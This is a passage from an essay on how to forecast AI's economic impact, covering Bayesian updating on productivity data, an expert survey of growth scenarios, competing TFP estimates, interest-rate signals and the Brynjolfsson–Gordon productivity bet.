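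For an ordinary productivity gain, the history of steam, electricity and computers supplies some of the missing information. It suggests that the yearly chance should start low and rise for a while, so an even spread is also wrong, but for a different reason than Davidson's rule. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent probability to a visible gain within twenty years, but only 5 percent to one in the first four. If those four years pass without a visible gain, the probability of one by the deadline falls only to 75/95, or 79 percent, because the forecaster hardly expected one that early.

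A transformation of the economy has no close precedents with a known delay, so Davidson's approach is more suitable for forecasting one. Using it alone would still be a mistake, because evidence about AI's abilities and automated research bears directly on how near a transformation is.

Davidson's model also helps with the objection that AI keeps changing. The forecaster chooses a starting date and leaves out earlier failures, which reveal little about the present chance of success. Someone who thinks useful AI agents arrived only in 2025 might count two failures instead of four, which would raise the next year's chance in the example above from 3.4 to 3.7 percent. The starting date makes little difference here because four failures are few compared with the 25 attempts implied by *p₁*. It could matter much more over many decades.

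### Rules for updating

Forecasters should write down what they would expect under each view before the figures appear, because afterwards they can too easily decide that their preferred view never implied a visible effect by then. They should also name the data series and the date they will read it, since statisticians may revise the numbers for years.

For example, the forecaster from the three-view example now gives a 34 percent chance that AI disappoints, 52 percent that it is an ordinary general-purpose technology and 14 percent that it brings a transformation by 2036. The forecaster might ask whether US labour productivity will grow by an average of more than 3.5 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. Ordinary variation gives this about a 4 percent chance if AI disappoints. The forecaster might put the chance at 15 percent if AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology and 40 percent if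 it brings a transformation by 2036. Growth above the threshold would then raise the probability of transformation from 14 to 38 percent, and growth below it would reduce the probability to 10 percent. A forecaster who finds either result absurd should change the likelihoods now, while nobody knows the outcome.

A forecaster should count each observation only once. Suppose 2027 is quiet too, and the chance of no visible effect from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2027 is 97 percent if AI disappoints, 86 percent if it is an ordinary general-purpose technology and 45 percent if a transformation is coming. These figures already include the years up to 2026, so the forecaster has to apply them to the original probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent, which gives an 11 percent probability of transformation. Applying them to the probabilities already updated for 2026 would count the earlier years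 twice and give 7 percent. To update the 2026 probabilities instead, the forecaster needs the chance that 2027 is quiet given that the previous years were. For transformation, that is 45 percent divided by the 60 percent chance of no visible effect through 2026, or 75 percent.

A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. GDP growth, labour productivity and TFP all depend on the same measure of output, so three flat series provide much less than three times the evidence of one. A base rate for technologies with little early impact already accounts for AI's small impact so far, so a forecaster who starts from it shouldn't lower it again for that reason. Davidson mentions the steadiness of American growth over 150 years as a possible reason to doubt that AGI is near. That record includes the past four years, so treating the lack of visible impact in those years as separate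 evidence would partly count it twice.

A forecaster should update separately on new evidence about what AI can do. Suppose that in 2028 firms can buy agents that learn an office job as well as a new employee does, and the forecaster thinks this is three times as likely if a transformation is coming by 2036 as it is otherwise. The odds of transformation then triple from 0.163 to 0.488, which raises the probability from 14 percent to 33 percent, even if the productivity figures are still flat.

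The new ability also changes what the forecaster should expect from later figures. Flat productivity in 2026 is fairly compatible with a coming transformation because AI agents still can't do most jobs. Flat productivity two years after the better agents went on sale would be much harder to reconcile with one. If the forecaster thought that result had a 20 percent chance if a transformation was coming and an 80 percent chance if not, the likelihood ratio would be 0.25, and the probability of a transformation would fall from 33 to 11 percent.

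## What have forecasters made of it, and how have their forecasts fared?

Forecasters rarely publish the likelihoods behind their predictions, so readers usually can't tell how much the small effects so far influenced those predictions. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked for written reasons as well as numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

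Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the sample may lean towards people already interested in the subject. Reweighting the economists by experience and continent barely changed the results, but it can't correct for differences in interest.

### Growth in three scenarios

Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

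- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

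Karger and colleagues told respondents that an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. They also said that the scenarios described abilities, and that adoption might come later.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. That put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4 percent, yet their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5 percent, barely above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years. The table combines the two groups of AI professionals, as the researchers did.

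| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These forecasts are more optimistic than they look. Eight of nine forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions put growth for 2025–29 at only 1.9 to 2.1 percent, partly because the population is ageing. The economists expected 2.0 percent if AI progress was slow.

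Timing also helps explain the low near-term figures for the rapid scenario. They are averages for 2025 to 2029, while the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so they mostly cover growth before AI would have those abilities. The economists' forecast for the late 2040s is much harder to explain. It implies that at least fifteen years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks, the American economy would be growing more slowly than it did between 1951 and 1973. AI professionals were divided about this period, and a quarter of them expected growth of 10 percent or more in the rapid scenario.

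### How far the forecasts rest on the past

The economists who expected modest growth from powerful AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to spread. One wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first." Others mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips.

Superforecasters cited past growth more often than any other reason for their forecasts. Many economists also started from it, especially when forecasting TFP in the slow scenario. Some expected AI to repeat the temporary boost of the late 1990s, and others cited the J-curve as a reason the gains would appear only later. Several noted that if AI raises output mainly because companies buy more data centres and chips, statisticians will attribute much of the gain to capital and little to TFP.

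The groups used much of the same history, so their similar medians shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The survey's interface also displayed past figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Anyone who starts from the 2.5 percent median and then lowers it because AI's effects have been small would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

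News about AI seems to change these forecasts very little. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, but its economic forecasts were much the same. The panels contained different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind about AI while keeping their view of the economy.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, people who expect explosive growth mostly expect much better AI than the sceptics do, and the two sides would largely agree about the effects of any given AI. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

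Suppose two forecasters both expect 4 percent growth with rapid AI progress and 2 percent without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 50 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.0 percent, and the forecasters disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 30 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth without it, but one expects 3 percent growth with it and the other expects 10 percent. Their overall forecasts are then 2.3 and 4.4 percent, only because they disagree about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

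Karger and colleagues separated these two kinds of disagreement by dividing up the variance, or spread, of the forecasts. In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about what would happen within a scenario made up 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would occur made up 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty about how fast the economy would grow, which would remain even if they knew how good AI would be.

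The second figure is tiny partly because the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. Raising that probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds only 0.13 points to the overall growth forecast. If they had expected 30 percent growth under rapid progress, as some writers on AI do, the same change would add nearly four points.

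The scenarios could also hide some disagreement about AI. Two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may have different AI systems in mind, and any difference between their growth forecasts then looks like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think it matters little, because the written reasons suggested that respondents read the scenarios in similar ways. They also admit that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations.

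Both conclusions could be right about different people. The economists in the survey disagree mainly about how an economy absorbs capable AI, whereas an economist and an AI company's chief executive may well disagree about what AI will be able to do. Better models could settle that disagreement, but settling the one among the economists requires evidence about adoption and output. For these economists, further years of flat figures should therefore matter more than further progress in AI.

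### Two answers from one formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel prize in 2024, produced the best-known low forecast that year. The formula he used has four inputs:

gain in TFP = share of GDP from tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks worth automating within ten years × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of income

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula, as MIT Stone Center shows in its comparison:

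| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of them worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large as Acemoglu's. None of these differences is enormous, but together they make the estimate ten times as large. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu's preferred figure is even lower, at about 0.55 percent over the decade. It is lower because he expects many of the remaining tasks to be harder for AI to learn.

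Korinek and colleagues used a similar calculation for their scenarios and got between 0.12 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030. In the highest case, AI affects half of all tasks and firms use it for 60 percent of the work in those tasks.

We will never be able to tell from national statistics whether Acemoglu's figure was right. If TFP were as noisy as labour productivity, his estimated effect of 0.07 percentage points a year would take about 1,700 years to reach two standard errors. Aghion and Bunel's larger estimate would take 18 years, which is longer than the decade their forecast covers.

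The inputs are easier to check. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks after ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's imply 30 percent. By the second quarter of 2026, American workers were using generative AI in 6.3 percent of their working hours. They thought it was saving them 2.2 percent of their hours, while Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of 1.2 percent of labour costs over the whole decade. The comparison is rough, because using a chatbot during an hour of work doesn't mean AI has taken over that hour's work, and workers don't turn all the time they save into output.

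Furman estimates that AI had added about half a point to productivity by mid-2026. That also makes Acemoglu's forecast look low, since it is nearly as much as he expects in ten years. But the gain is far below the pace that Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply. The most likely outcome is somewhere between the two forecasts, and at present it looks closer to Acemoglu's.

Acemoglu has hardly changed his view. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that he still saw no clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs, although he named AI agents as one of the main things to watch. In August he told Fortune (2026) that AI needed "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside programming.

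His July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers?*, predicts that AI will be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely in the next ten years. It uses speech recognition as a warning. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing for two decades because of company takeovers, poorly chosen markets and incompatible software. However, 95 percent accuracy means one wrong word in twenty, and better software later helped make dictation popular.

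### What interest rates can reveal

Investors also make forecasts when they buy bonds. In their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (later one of Karger's co-authors) and Zachary Mazlish argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. People who expect to soon be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and those who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

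A standard formula for the real interest rate is:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is expected consumption growth, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *δ* is zero, *θ* is 1 and *g* is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If people became certain of 10 percent growth, the rate would rise to 11 percent.

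Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly. But a modest probability would be much harder to detect in interest rates. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will make people ten times richer within ten years, and expect 2 percent growth otherwise. With *θ* at 1, that chance makes a bond that pays out in ten years worth about 9 percent less to them, which adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. A 50 percent chance would add nearly 6 points.

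In July 2026 Stanford's Transformation Tracker rated real interest rates as mild evidence of transformation. A rise of 6 points would almost certainly have been rated as strong evidence, so investors as a group clearly don't think a transformation within ten years is as likely as not. They may see a 10 percent chance or none; the data are compatible with both, because government borrowing, central banks and the data-centre boom can each move rates by a point.

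The argument also assumes that investors with strong views on AI can move the market. Someone who expects a transformation could bet against long-term government bonds, but might wait years to be paid, and someone who expects extinction gains nothing from winning that bet. The few people who follow AI closely may have too little money to change the price of those bonds.

Transformative AI could even push interest rates down for a while. A programmer who expects to lose their job to AI in five years has a good reason to save more now, even if the country as a whole gets richer. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term American interest rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On the simple argument, rates should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth. The fall could reflect workers'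 fears, or investors may have found the releases disappointing. Moderate rates are therefore only weak evidence against a coming boom, though they are good evidence that markets aren't confident of one.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon chose a simpler test, a bet registered on the website Long Bets on whether productivity in American private nonfarm business will grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Brynjolfsson says it will. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, his friend and co-author Andrew McAfee explains that Brynjolfsson expected AI to spread through almost every industry, though with a delay. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s.

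Brynjolfsson is well ahead in his bet with Gordon. Measured productivity has grown by about 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. If that is also the average for the bet's series so far, Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 0.8 percent a year over the remaining three and a quarter years, which would be slower than in the 2010s.

Such a slowdown is possible. According to EPI's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth*, predictions of the next five years' growth based on the past ten would have missed by an average of 0.87 points. To win the bet, Gordon needs growth about 1.2 points below its long-run average of 2 percent, and errors of the usual size suggest roughly a one-in-seven chance of that. Revisions could also lower the growth already recorded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance on the bet's page,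 *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That now looks low, and a figure above 80 percent seems reasonable.

But winning the bet would do little to show that Brynjolfsson was right about AI. The threshold of 1.8 percent was high compared with growth in the 2010s, but it is below the long-run average. If growth without AI averages 2 percent and varies as much as it has since 1987, Brynjolfsson would win about two-thirds of the time. If AI added half a percentage point every year, he would win about 94 percent of the time. A win would therefore raise the odds that AI added that much by a factor of only 1.4. A loss would be more informative, cutting those odds to about a fifth of what they were.

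The dates weaken the test further, because the bet includes the pandemic jump of 2020, which came before ChatGPT was released. Daniel Rock, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors on the J-curve, told McAfee that any AI gains now in the statistics probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, since generative AI is too new to show up. If Rock is right, Brynjolfsson could win because of AI, and we would still learn almost nothing about today's models from the result.

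### Scores so far

Some narrower forecasts already have results. In Metaculus' *will the annual rate of US labor productivity growth* (2020), 38 forecasters gave a 42 percent chance that productivity would grow by at least 2 percent in 2025. On current figures it grew by 2.3 percent. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, which here gives (1 − 0.42)², or 0.34. A perfect score is zero, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The forecasters were slightly too pessimistic, but a single question is weak evidence of their skill, because events with a 42 percent chance happen often.

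Brynjolfsson erred in the other direction. In February 2026 he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, according to Fortune, though he warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth. The official figure for 2025 is now 0.4 points lower.

The Congressional Budget Office was years late in recognising the productivity revival of the 1990s, but it has moved earlier with AI. In February 2026 it added a productivity gain from AI to its main forecast for the first time, a change that CSIS reported with some alarm. If productivity doesn't rise as forecast, the government will collect less tax than planned. Nobody can score this forecast yet, and a gain of a few tenths of a point would be hard to confirm even after ten years.

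Forecasts about the use of AI can be checked sooner. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected the share of working hours assisted by generative AI to rise from an estimated 3.35 percent in 2024 to 10.1 percent in 2030, or a little over one percentage point a year. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share is slightly ahead of that pace, but it rose by only 0.6 points in the latest year. If it continues to rise at the slower rate, it will be close to 8 percent in 2030, which is what the economists expected if AI progress was slow.

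The boldest forecasts will be the easiest to check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years and eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports an April 2026 speech in which Acemoglu rejected widespread automation on that timetable. The economists in the survey expected unemployment of 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent with rapid AI progress. Ordinary noise in the data couldn't explain a gap that wide, though a severe recession could. Amodei should therefore get credit for unemployment above 10 percent by 2030 only if the losses are concentrated in the jobs that AI can do.
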